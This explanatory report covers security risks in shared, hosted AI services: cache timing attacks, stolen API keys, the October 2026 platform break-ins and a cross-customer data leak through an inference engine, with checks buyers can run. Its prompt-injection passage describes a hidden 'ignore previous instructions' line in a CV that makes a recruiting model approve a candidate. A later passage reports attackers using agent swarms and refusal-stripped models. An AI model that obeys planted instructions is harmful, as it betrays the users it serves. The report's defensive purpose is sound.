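# Security risks of shared, hosted AI services: how they fail, what vendors should disclose and how buyers can check

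## How a shared AI service is built and whom it must keep apart

A shared AI service runs large language models for many customers on the same machines. Customers send text over the internet, the provider's computers generate a response, and each customer pays according to how much text it sends and receives. Most organisations that use language models get them this way. Security engineers call each customer a tenant and the separation between tenants isolation. Isolation requires that nothing one tenant can see or do depends on another tenant's private data.

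Web hosts and cloud databases have had to isolate customers from one another for decades. Language models make this harder because the machines running them hold a large, fast-changing store of data that the model computes from customers' text, and providers save a great deal of money by reusing it. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud companies run these models, describes how this store has turned services that once kept nothing between requests into "intensely stateful systems".

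### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, such as a common word or part of a rare one. Software called an inference engine runs the model on graphics processors; vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. The engine handles each request in two phases. The first, prefill, processes all the tokens of the prompt, largely in parallel. The second, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

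For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, the key encodes what the token represents and the value holds the information the token can contribute to others. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the keys so far and uses the resulting scores to weight the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the engine stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again at every step.

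It takes up a lot of room. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size for one request as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b \text{ bytes,}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), $D$ the length of each list, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. For a model like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 80 layers, 8 heads, lists of 128 numbers and two bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128K tokens then needs about 40 GiB, which is half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre graphics processor.

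### Why providers share machines

One reason to share a model among customers is the price of the hardware. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has more than a trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 560 GB. Cloudflare, a network company whose Workers AI service hosts open models, calculates in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that just loading the model takes at least eight H100 GPUs. A customer with a private copy would pay for all eight even when it wasn't using them, such as at night or at weekends.

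Sharing also gets more work out of each processor. During decode, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, but one read can serve many requests at once. In Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a single request to Kimi K2.6 ran at 137 tokens per second, while 32 simultaneous requests ran at 1,558 tokens per second in total. That is about eleven times the output, with each request running at about a third of the speed. Memory for the KV cache then ran out. Cloudflare stored the cache at half the precision, which made room for 64 requests and cut the cost per token by roughly 30%.

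Li and colleagues explain that continuous batching lets an engine's scheduler change the set of active requests at each decode step, so requests of different lengths and from different owners keep entering and leaving one pool of memory. Customers with their own fine-tuned models may also share a base model. Noor and colleagues describe deployments in which thousands of small add-ons, each adapted to a specialised use, run on a single one.

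### Prefix caching

An engine can save further work when two prompts begin alike. OpenAI uses this pair:

- she sat by the river bank
- she sat by the river bank on a cloudy day

Once the engine has processed the first prompt, it holds keys and values for those six words. For the second prompt, it can load them and compute only the part that begins with "on". If the second prompt started with "he", the engine could reuse none of them, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. This reuse is called prefix caching, and providers often sell it as prompt caching.

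A prompt must contain at least 1,024 tokens to be cached on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's newest. Applications reach this easily because every request opens with the same instructions, tool descriptions and often reference documents. Caching lowers the price of input. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* lists the Claude Fable 5.2 model at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 when the tokens come from the cache. Caching also shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer. In 2,300 test runs by OpenAI, the first token came 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts above 150,000.

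To find a match, the engine has to label what it has stored. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out the usual method. The engine cuts the prompt into blocks of $B$ tokens and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each:

$$h_0 = H(\text{first } B \text{ tokens}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{next } B \text{ tokens}).$$

Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so a match on block $j$ means that everything up to that point is identical. The formula does not include the tenant, so if two customers send prompts that begin the same way to the same engine, the second reuses the blocks computed for the first and gets its answer sooner. This time difference makes timing attacks possible.

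Large providers therefore add their own restriction to the engine's method. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras all limit cache reuse to a single customer organisation. Anthropic also separates workspaces, the subdivisions of a customer's account, on its own service and on Microsoft Foundry, but on Amazon Bedrock it separates only organisations. A bank that gave its lawyers and its traders separate workspaces would have two caches on Anthropic's own service or Foundry, but only one on Bedrock.

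A model provider also treats a software company with five hundred clients as one organisation. OpenAI lets such a company attach a different cache key to each client's requests. According to its documentation, the keys make bills easier to explain and help prevent one client from learning what another sent by submitting guesses and watching for cache hits.

### The path of a request

Suppose an insurer's claims application sends a model an accident report to summarise. The request passes through these steps, all of which also handle other tenants' traffic.

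1. The application sends the prompt to a gateway, a service that accepts requests from many users and forwards them to model providers. Often the gateway uses its own credentials, in which case the provider sees a single customer and only the gateway can tell the insurer from anyone else. Under the alternative, bring your own key, the insurer's own credential travels through the gateway. Tenants share the gateway's software and, where it stores credentials, that store.

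2. The provider authenticates the request. It checks the secret key that came with it and attaches the identity of an account. Tenants share the login service and its database, and all later separation relies on this identity being right.

3. A scheduler picks a machine. OpenAI routes by the current load and by a hash of the prompt's opening tokens, so that similar requests land where a cached prefix may be waiting. At Cloudflare the load balancer also rewrites answers as they stream back, to add the count of cached tokens. Tenants share the queue and a program that handles everyone's text.

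4. The inference engine runs prefill, often on a different server from decode. Computing speed limits prefill and memory limits decode, so Cloudflare gives each phase its own pool of machines and sends the KV cache from one to the other over a fast network. Tenants share the processors, the model's weights and the network.

5. The KV cache goes into graphics processor memory, which the engine divides into small blocks. Each request has a block table, a list of the physical blocks that belong to it. *BlockJack* (2026) describes how the engine takes the block number from this table for both reading and writing, so a wrong number leads straight to another request's data. Engines commonly leave old contents in place until new data overwrites them, as the German trade publication KIberblick notes, because wiping costs time. Hundreds of requests use the same physical cache at once, and at Cloudflare's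 volumes "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly".

6. Some providers copy the cache to storage outside the machine. Cloudflare shares it across a whole cluster and extends it onto solid-state drives. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the stored data then outlives the machine that wrote it, and that the key of this outer store, which is separate from the engine's own, decides which requests count as the same across the fleet.

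7. Logging systems record the exchange. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of business use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. Logs can hold readable text long after the request has left the processors, and tenants share the systems that store and search them.

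8. Billing counts the tokens. The counts go back to the customer with the answer and separate cached tokens from new ones, so the customer can see directly whether a prompt hit the cache. Tenants share the metering system.

Vendors also differ in where they keep the cached data and for how long. Anthropic holds it only in memory, for at least five minutes or an hour depending on what the customer paid for. OpenAI may keep it encrypted in storage next to the processors for up to 24 hours.

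### Documents, sandboxes, memory and connected accounts

Besides returning text, newer services let the model fetch information and take actions, and the provider must isolate each tool or data source it adds. The most common addition is a store of the customer's documents. The service searches it for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the service searches the wrong customer's files, the model will summarise them in its answer.

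Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, need more infrastructure. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare supplies them with storage that preserves their state and with sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where they can run code. Sandboxes carry the ordinary risks of shared computing. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that researchers at the company Accomplish had found a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Agent memory carries information from one session into the next, so anything false or malicious that gets into it can return weeks later. Many agents also have access to a user's email, calendar or code repository, and whoever controls the agent can use those accounts.

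An attacker can gain that control through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

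Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. The damage therefore depends mostly on what the customer has connected to the model. If the model can only return a summary, an attacker can make it return a bad one, but if it has access to a mailbox, the attacker can make it send the contents away.

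### Parties, attackers and harms

Up to four parties handle a request: the customer, the gateway, the model provider that runs the inference engine, and the computing cloud that owns the machines. One company may fill several of these roles, and several companies may offer the same model, so a buyer cannot tell from the model's name alone who holds the data. Cloudflare, for example, runs Moonshot's models in its own data centres, so it is both provider and cloud, and Moonshot, which trained them, need not see the request. Customers can use the same Claude model through Anthropic or Amazon, with the different cache boundaries described above.

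The attacker most specific to shared services is another paying tenant, who has a valid account, can send any prompt, and can study the answers, delays and token counts that come back. An outsider has no account and must steal a credential, break into an exposed system, or plant text where a customer's model will read it. An insider works for the gateway, the provider or the cloud and already has access to logs or machines. A fourth kind of attacker comes in through a supplier, such as the maker of a software library or a subprocessor (a company that handles customer data for the provider). Isolation between tenants does little against a malicious update to the inference engine, since the engine can read every tenant's prompts.

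Security specialists sort the resulting harms into three kinds, two of which are loss of confidentiality and loss of integrity. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads what they should not, as when 155 answers from the GLM-5.3 model on Workers AI contained text from other customers' requests. Integrity is lost when someone tampers with data or results and makes them wrong, as happened with the recruiter's approved candidate, even though nothing leaked.

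A loss of availability means that customers cannot use the service. In Cloudflare's test at full precision, 32 requests filled the cache and the system could not admit a 33rd, so a single tenant who held all 32 places would have shut out everyone else. Limits on each customer's request rate guard against this, but a tenant can still make the service worse for others. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) notes that stored prefixes compete for the same finite memory and the engine must discard some to make room. A tenant who floods the cache can therefore push out other tenants' prefixes. Those tenants' requests still succeed, but more slowly and at full price.

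## Estimating what one break-in at a provider can reach

A break-in at a shared provider can give an attacker the data, access keys and computing budgets of thousands of companies, while a break-in at one company's own model server yields that company's data. Attackers therefore have reason to try much harder to get into a shared provider. How far the damage spreads depends on what the provider stores and which other systems an attacker can reach with it. At least nine companies that host AI software or sell AI tools to developers disclosed break-ins in October 2026, and their notices and those of their customers can be used to trace the damage from one firm to the next.

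### What a provider holds

A shared service usually has several things worth stealing:

- Prompts and logs contain whatever customers typed, such as contracts, source code and personal details. They also contain passwords and keys that people pasted in, which a thief can use to enter other systems.
- Provider keys, the secret keys sent with each request to a model company, let a thief run models at the owner's expense. Thieves can also sell them.
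- Tokens for connected accounts let a service read a customer's email, files or code without asking for a password each time. A thief who copies a token gets the same access.
- Model weights include versions that customers have paid to fine-tune. A customer can cancel a stolen key but can't take back a copied model.
- Computing capacity has a value of its own. A thief who controls the machines can mine cryptocurrency on them or run models for other people.

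Many keys are stored in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Hosting companies store these for their customers, and they can leak through a chain of suppliers. Trend Micro describes an intrusion that began around June 2024, in which attackers used the link between Context.ai, an AI company, and Google Workspace accounts to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites. The attackers exposed the environment variables of some Vercel customers, who could be affected even if they had no account with Context.ai. Vercel disclosed the intrusion in April 2026.

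### How thieves sell stolen model access

Security firms call the theft of model access LLMjacking. The thief connects stolen keys to a relay, sells access through it, and leaves the keys' owners to pay. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. Greig also reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw victims billed more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total before they cut off access.

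One source of demand for stolen keys is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes many answers, and model companies try to block customers who collect them in bulk. Stolen keys let the buyer spread the requests over many legitimate accounts.

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows two stolen business keys from theft to sale. Read and McCarthy, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, traced both keys to one of the October break-ins. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, the same small program made 14 to 120 calls a day on each key, apparently to check that the key still worked.

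On the fourth day after the test, the thieves began using one of the keys heavily. They sent one request to each available model, looked up the account's limits, and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly seven a second. About 90% succeeded. The key's policy allowed requests to any region, so the thieves spread their calls across regions around the world and hit rate limits on only about 6% of them.

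A spending alarm would probably have missed the days of low use. Until then, both keys had been used mostly from the vendor's own machines, so a rule accepting them only from those addresses would have blocked the first test. That rule would not stop a thief who sends requests from inside the vendor's network.

### The October 2026 break-ins

Read and McCarthy listed nine platforms on 30 October: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By 3 November they had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Arghire (2026) names a thirteenth, WorkOS, in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

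The attackers got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI all blamed stolen credentials. Lightning AI had already suffered a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that others install, but Read and McCarthy do not establish that the credentials came from it. Warp pointed to an outside vendor, OpenCode to a "legacy system", and Railway to its build system. No single flaw connects the break-ins, but in all the public reports the attackers went looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

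Railway's account is the most detailed. The company builds and hosts customers' applications, and it ran several builds on the same virtual machine, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, the attack went as follows:

1. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read files on the host machine, outside the attacker's own build. One contained a credential that build servers used to log in to internal systems.
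2. Railway had meant this credential only for finishing builds, but its scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. The attacker used it to read records of other builds, including some of their secrets.
3. One of those builds was for Railway's own support site. Through it the attacker copied the company's internal source code, and could then search the code for further weaknesses.
4. Unusual requests set off an alert at 13:58, six and a half hours after the first exploit. Railway replaced the credential that evening without knowing that the attacker had the code.
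5. The attacker found a second way in, and Railway did not fully remove them until 09:24 the next day.

The isolation flaw alone exposed some files on one machine. The damage spread because the credential gave access to more than Railway had intended. The attacker eventually obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) gives this as an upper limit because investigators could not tell which values the attacker had recovered. TechRadar (2026) puts the unauthorised AI use that followed at roughly $740,000.

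### From Fireworks to its customers' customers

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two bulletins with notices from three companies that used it. On 6 October Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. It first said it had no evidence of access to models or datasets. On 9 November it said the access also included account and billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed that on 24 October the attacker had reached its development machines through a cloud company that hosted them.

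Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the break-in, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alerts did not fire. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connections.

The coding company Cursor had also issued Fireworks a key, and according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, its own breach began with the theft of that key. The key gave access to stored records of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to get into more of Cursor's systems. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attacker then used those systems to replace a popular extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, with a copy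 meant to install a backdoor on developers' computers. Cursor's marketplace served the copy for about eleven hours on 29 October. Cursor's *Security notice* of that day put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. The stolen key allowed only reading, but the credentials it exposed still let the attacker tamper with software.

Notion, which makes a shared workspace for documents, used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats by topic or purpose for a usage report. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that chat transcripts leaked from under 1% of workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or the workspace, though the text could still reveal either.

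According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the second bulletin, Fireworks keeps no prompts or answers from its inference service by default and found no evidence that any had leaked. Notion's transcripts, however, were in a dataset. A buyer who relies on a promise of zero retention therefore has to ask which products it covers, because one product may store a conversation that another does not.

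### What the notices say about AI agents

Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working on an attack at once. Cooper and colleagues describe "a contest of agent speed" with Railway's defenders, in which the attacker tried many routes in parallel and moved quickly once it had the source code. Citing Wiz, they say that the attacker used models altered to remove their refusals.

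This makes it likely that agents did part of the work. It is much less clear how much a person directed them, and parallel probing alone would not settle that, since ordinary scripts can also probe in parallel. Read and McCarthy noted at the end of October that most of the incidents still lacked detailed technical information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that an autonomous agent system carried out an earlier intrusion, in July, from start to finish.

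It is also unclear whether one group was behind the series. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated gang, while OpenCode and CommandCode described attempts at distillation. Both accounts could be true if the gang was selling to people who wanted to train models. David notes that no public statement confirms that even the Uber, Cursor and Notion cases came from a single intrusion, and Fireworks has not explained how anyone got its internal credentials.

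### Flaws in gateways and inference engines

A gateway is an especially good target because it collects other people's keys. In August, Microsoft (2026) published its investigation of an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that let a request get past the login. They then read the keys in the running program's environment, including one for its database, and copied more keys from that database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and left themselves a way back in.

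The same report covers RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents. Attackers changed the program to send them each new provider key as a user entered it. If a company suspected theft and replaced its key through the same settings page, the attackers would have received the new key too. In a third case, attackers probably bypassed the login of Kestra, a tool for automating workflows, then read secrets from neighbouring programs and mined cryptocurrency. Some of the malicious code in these attacks had the tidy structure and explanatory comments typical of machine-written code, but Microsoft declined to conclude that a machine wrote it.

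Wiz put decoy AI services online for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and several others, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

Inference engines have had serious flaws too. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one in SGLang, CVE-2026-3060, in the part of the engine that splits work between machines. Anyone on the network could run programs on the server, because that part accepted data from them in a format that can carry commands. Version 0.5.10 fixed the flaw. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published six more. Attackers could exploit most of them without a login and, depending on the settings, could run commands, read keys or copy the model's weights. CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers, and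 no patches were available that day.

Neither notice reports attacks using these SGLang flaws. The engine is much harder to reach if the provider keeps it off untrusted networks, but an attacker who took it over could read the prompts passing through it.

Attackers have exploited a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments and models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 August that CVE-2026-64849 let an outsider make an MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and return the responses. Because the internal services trusted the server, attackers could collect cloud credentials without breaking into those services directly.

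### Expected loss and the worst case

Suppose that 1,000 firms each run their own system, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Alternatively, all 1,000 use one provider, which has a 1% chance, and any breach there reaches all of them. These numbers are assumed, to show how the calculation works. The expected number of firms breached in a year is

$$E = N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of firms, $p$ the yearly chance of a breach and $f$ the average share of firms that one breach reaches. For the provider this is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 10$. Separate systems give $1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$, since each breach reaches only its own firm. Sharing halves each firm's risk.

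The distribution of losses is very different, though. If breaches are independent, most years have between 11 and 29 of them, and fewer than one year in ten thousand has more than 40. With the shared provider, 99 years in 100 have none and the other has 1,000. An insurer with reserves for 100 claims would be safe if breaches were independent, but the first breach of a shared provider would ruin it. The difference also matters to each customer, because after a shared breach it would be looking for a new provider and outside investigators at the same time as 999 others.

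The assumption that a breach reaches everyone looks too pessimistic for stolen data. Railway's figure was at most 1.85% of workspaces, and Notion's was below 1%. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) puts Cursor's figures at under 0.05% of users for coding records and under 0.01% of customers for credentials. The table shows how much a smaller reach changes the result. It keeps the provider's yearly chance of a breach at 1%, and all its numbers are again assumed.

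| Arrangement | Expected firms breached per year | Chance that all 1,000 fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 2% each | 20 | practically zero |
| Shared, a breach reaches everyone | 10 | 1% |
| Shared, a breach reaches 2% of firms | 0.2 | zero |
| Shared, nine breaches in ten reach 2% and the tenth reaches everyone | 1.18 | 0.1% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a thief with a low-level credential reaches some customers and one who controls the login service may reach all of them. About 85% of the expected loss in that row comes from the rare breach that reaches every customer. A buyer can therefore learn little about the largest part of the risk from a record of small incidents.

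The published shares also count all accounts equally, although Railway's attacker went after those with AI keys, and a large company may have more to lose than hundreds of hobby projects. They leave out the disruption caused by the response. Railway paused all deployments and urged every user to replace every stored secret (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*), so perhaps one workspace in fifty lost data, but all of them had work to do. Zeabur's customers will all lose their service because the company decided to shut down after its break-in. The shares also cover only the provider's own customers, not people further down the chain, such as Uber's drivers.

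Separate systems can also fail together. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) describes an attack involving LiteLLM that exposed firms with no provider in common. If all 1,000 firms in the example ran the same gateway, one malicious update could hit most of them, and the worst case would be far more than 20 breaches a year. Firms that run their own systems also have to find and close exposed services themselves.

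The provider's 1% yearly chance of a break-in is the least certain number. A provider can afford a larger security team than most of its customers, but it also attracts more skilled attackers. If every break-in at the provider reaches all customers, sharing lowers the expected loss only when that chance is below 2%. With the mixture in the last row, the limit is about 17%. The October series cannot be used to estimate the chance, because it counts only platforms that disclosed a break-in, not how many were attacked or how many exist.

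A buyer can estimate its own exposure without knowing that rate. For each key, token and dataset it gives a provider, it can list what a thief could open with it, how much they could spend, and how long it would take to cut off. David recommends restricting each key to the systems and network addresses it needs, sending as little data as possible, and practising how to cut off access. Microsoft also recommends spending limits for each team. If a key has a firm limit of $1,000 a day and its owner takes three days to notice a theft, the thief can run up at most $3,000 in charges, but the limit does not protect data that the key can read.

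## Finding the faults that hand one customer's data to another

A shared service can expose customers' data without anyone breaking in. If its software loses track of which memory, disk space or documents belong to whom, a customer may receive someone else's text in an ordinary answer. These faults are hard to notice because there is no intruder to detect, and the provider's monitoring may count the request as a success. One such fault exposed Cloudflare customers' text to other customers through the GLM-5.3 model between 27 August and 9 September 2026.

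### How GLM-5.3 answered with other customers' text

Cloudflare ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a context window (the most text the model can handle in one request) of 1,048,576 tokens. The machines that ran prefill had room in their KV cache for only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of that.

Such a shortfall can easily arise with a model this large, because an engine sets aside a fixed pool of memory for the cache and the model's weights already take up much of the processor's memory. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes hardware that could not run GLM-5.3 at its full context length until the engine's developers found a new way to move part of the cache elsewhere.

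Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch. According to KIberblick, it expected SGLang to refuse any prompt that did not fit. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) and KIberblick together give the sequence that followed instead:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, which was still within the model's context window.
2. SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a placeholder one token long.
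3. A later check looked at whether the request had finished, but not at whether SGLang had rejected it. The request therefore carried on.
4. Prefill wrote a single page, or block, of cache for the placeholder.
5. Decode read all the pages reserved for the original prompt. Except for that single page, they still held keys and values from earlier requests, because the engine does not wipe pages between uses.
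6. The model treated this leftover data as its prompt and wrote a fluent answer. The customer received it with HTTP status code 200, which means success.

If each page holds 64 tokens, a prompt of 700,000 tokens needs 10,938 pages. Prefill fills one and leaves old contents in the other 10,937. The customer needed no special skill to read those contents, because the model turned the stored numbers back into text.

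Other customers' data appeared in 155 answers, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, and the requests looked like normal use of long prompts. The number of affected answers was probably small because few customers send prompts that long. Someone who understood the fault could have sent many more of them, but could not have chosen whose data came back. One answer could draw on pages left by several customers, so the number of customers whose data leaked may differ from the number of answers.

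Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the problem late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes, withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40. Cloudflare published its full account on 26 October. Prefill now has room for about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and a patched SGLang rejects over-long prompts before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare also compares the pool size with the context length before deploying a model.

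The larger pool would have prevented this incident, but the patch gives more lasting protection because the pool's size can change. KIberblick advises operators to compare the two numbers again whenever they change the model's weights, their numerical precision or the way the engine splits work between processors. These all affect how much memory is left for the cache. SGLang logs the pool's size at startup, so the comparison takes a minute.

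### Why Cloudflare's tests passed

Before launch, Cloudflare tested whether the service returned the right status codes and streamed answers properly, but not whether the answers were correct. A leaking request passed both tests because it returned a success code and a steady stream of text. It might also have done well on a speed test, since prefill had processed one token instead of hundreds of thousands and the answer could have started unusually soon.

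A simple content test would probably have exposed the fault. The tester puts one invented fact near the start of a long document and another near the end, then asks the model for both. The test should use prompts just under 681,280 tokens, just over that length and close to the full context window. Above 681,280 tokens, the model never received the document, so it would almost certainly have failed to give the invented facts.

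Such a test shows the answer is wrong, but it may not show that the fault leaks data. On a machine that has handled no other traffic, the old pages may be empty or contain only data from earlier tests. To check for a leak, the tester can first use a second account to fill the cache with canaries, which are unique fake secrets that raise an alert if anyone uses them. If a canary then appears in an answer to the first account, the two accounts are not isolated.

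An earlier warning came on 6 July, more than seven weeks before the model's launch, when another SGLang user reported that the engine produced garbage after it aborted a prefill request. The report described a quality problem and did not mention a data leak. The same fault could cause both, because leftover data that looks like nonsense on a developer's own machine may appear on a shared one as text from another customer's contract. Anyone who maintains a shared engine should therefore treat unexplained nonsense as a possible leak until they find the cause.

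### Cancelled requests and late writes

The SGLang team looked for related faults and found a wider class, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". An ordinary use-after-free happens when a program releases memory but keeps using it after the memory has been given to something else. In the distributed version, one machine releases the memory while another is still writing to it.

Suppose a prefill server is sending Alice's cache to a decode server when she closes her browser. The decode server cancels her request and reassigns its memory pages to Bob's. The prefill server is still sending, so the rest of Alice's data arrives in pages that now belong to Bob's request. The model may then answer Bob using part of Alice's prompt. This can happen because the network uses RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the programs running there.

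The more data is in transit, the longer the period in which such an accident can happen. The 40 GiB cache for a 128K-token prompt would take about 0.9 seconds to cross a 400-gigabit-per-second network. An engine can begin sending before prefill has finished, but on a busy service many customers will still cancel during a transfer.

KIberblick reports that the problem affects SGLang's default configurations as far back as the 0.4 series, from early 2025. It arises only when prefill and decode run on separate servers and Mooncake, NIXL or MORI transfers the cache between them. Unlike Cloudflare's incident, it does not require an unusually long prompt.

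ChatGPT had a similar leak in March 2023, when some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to a library that reused database connections. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before the reply came back, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it. The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI later added a check that the data returned belonged to the user who requested it.

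On 3 August, about three weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch, Cloudflare described how it protected the cache that requests share, including with integrity checks. Its stated reason was that compressing the cache and the model's weights puts more requests on the same hardware. Checking that each request reads only its own pages protects against a wrong page number, but it would not have been enough for GLM-5.3. In that case, decode read pages that were reserved for the request but had not been written to since their last use.

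An engine therefore also has to confirm that prefill has filled every page decode is about to read. To prevent late writes, it must keep a cancelled request's pages out of use until the sending machine confirms that it has stopped sending. Wiping each page before reuse would stop the model reading old data, but it would not prevent a write that arrives after the wipe.

SGLang has an option that compares checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, to detect whether the cache changed on its way from prefill to decode. It is off by default because it slows the engine, and it does not yet work with every model design. A checksum of the pages that prefill sent would not detect pages it never sent, so the engine also needs to check the number of pages.

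The fixes arrived over several versions. Version 0.5.21 protects installations that use Mooncake or NIXL, but those that use MORI need 0.5.22, released on 19 October. Cloudflare recommends 0.5.22 or later for everyone. Some fixes came only in 0.5.23, and older series will not receive any of them. A provider that runs SGLang with separate prefill and decode servers should therefore be able to tell a buyer its exact version, which transfer program it uses and whether checksums are on.

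SGLang has since moved to version 1.0, released on 4 December. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from the organisation behind the engine, says the release consolidates existing features and sets clearer rules for upgrades. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean developers' summary, explains that the engine now rejects some settings that earlier versions adjusted or ignored with only a warning. The operator sees an error when the server starts, or the client receives an error code, which should help prevent unnoticed misconfigurations.

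Even so, a provider running 1.0 may not have every security fix. PyTorchKR found that two fixes announced for 1.0 were missing from the released version. One of them stops the engine from fetching images and other media from private network addresses, which guards against the same kind of internal request that attackers used on MLflow. The project has also replaced its old gateway with a new router that cannot yet encrypt connections, limit request rates or check clients' keys. An operator who switches to the router needs to put another program in front of it to do those jobs.

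### Leftover disks and shared machines

Disk space can leak data in much the same way as a KV cache. Accomplish found a flaw in Cloudflare's container service that let customers read data that other accounts' deleted containers had left on shared servers, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026).

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where its contents are, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. This is harmless as long as the next user can read only what they wrote. A provider can ensure that by wiping disk space before reassigning it. It can also encrypt each customer's disk under a separate key and destroy the key when the customer deletes the container, which makes the old data unreadable.

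A provider can test this easily, because it controls where containers run. It writes a canary from one test account, deletes the container, starts another on the same server from a second account and searches the whole disk, including the space that appears to be empty. An outsider has to rely on chance to reach the same server. If a service has $m$ servers and assigns each new container to one at random, the chance of reaching a particular server at least once in $n$ attempts is

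$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n.$$

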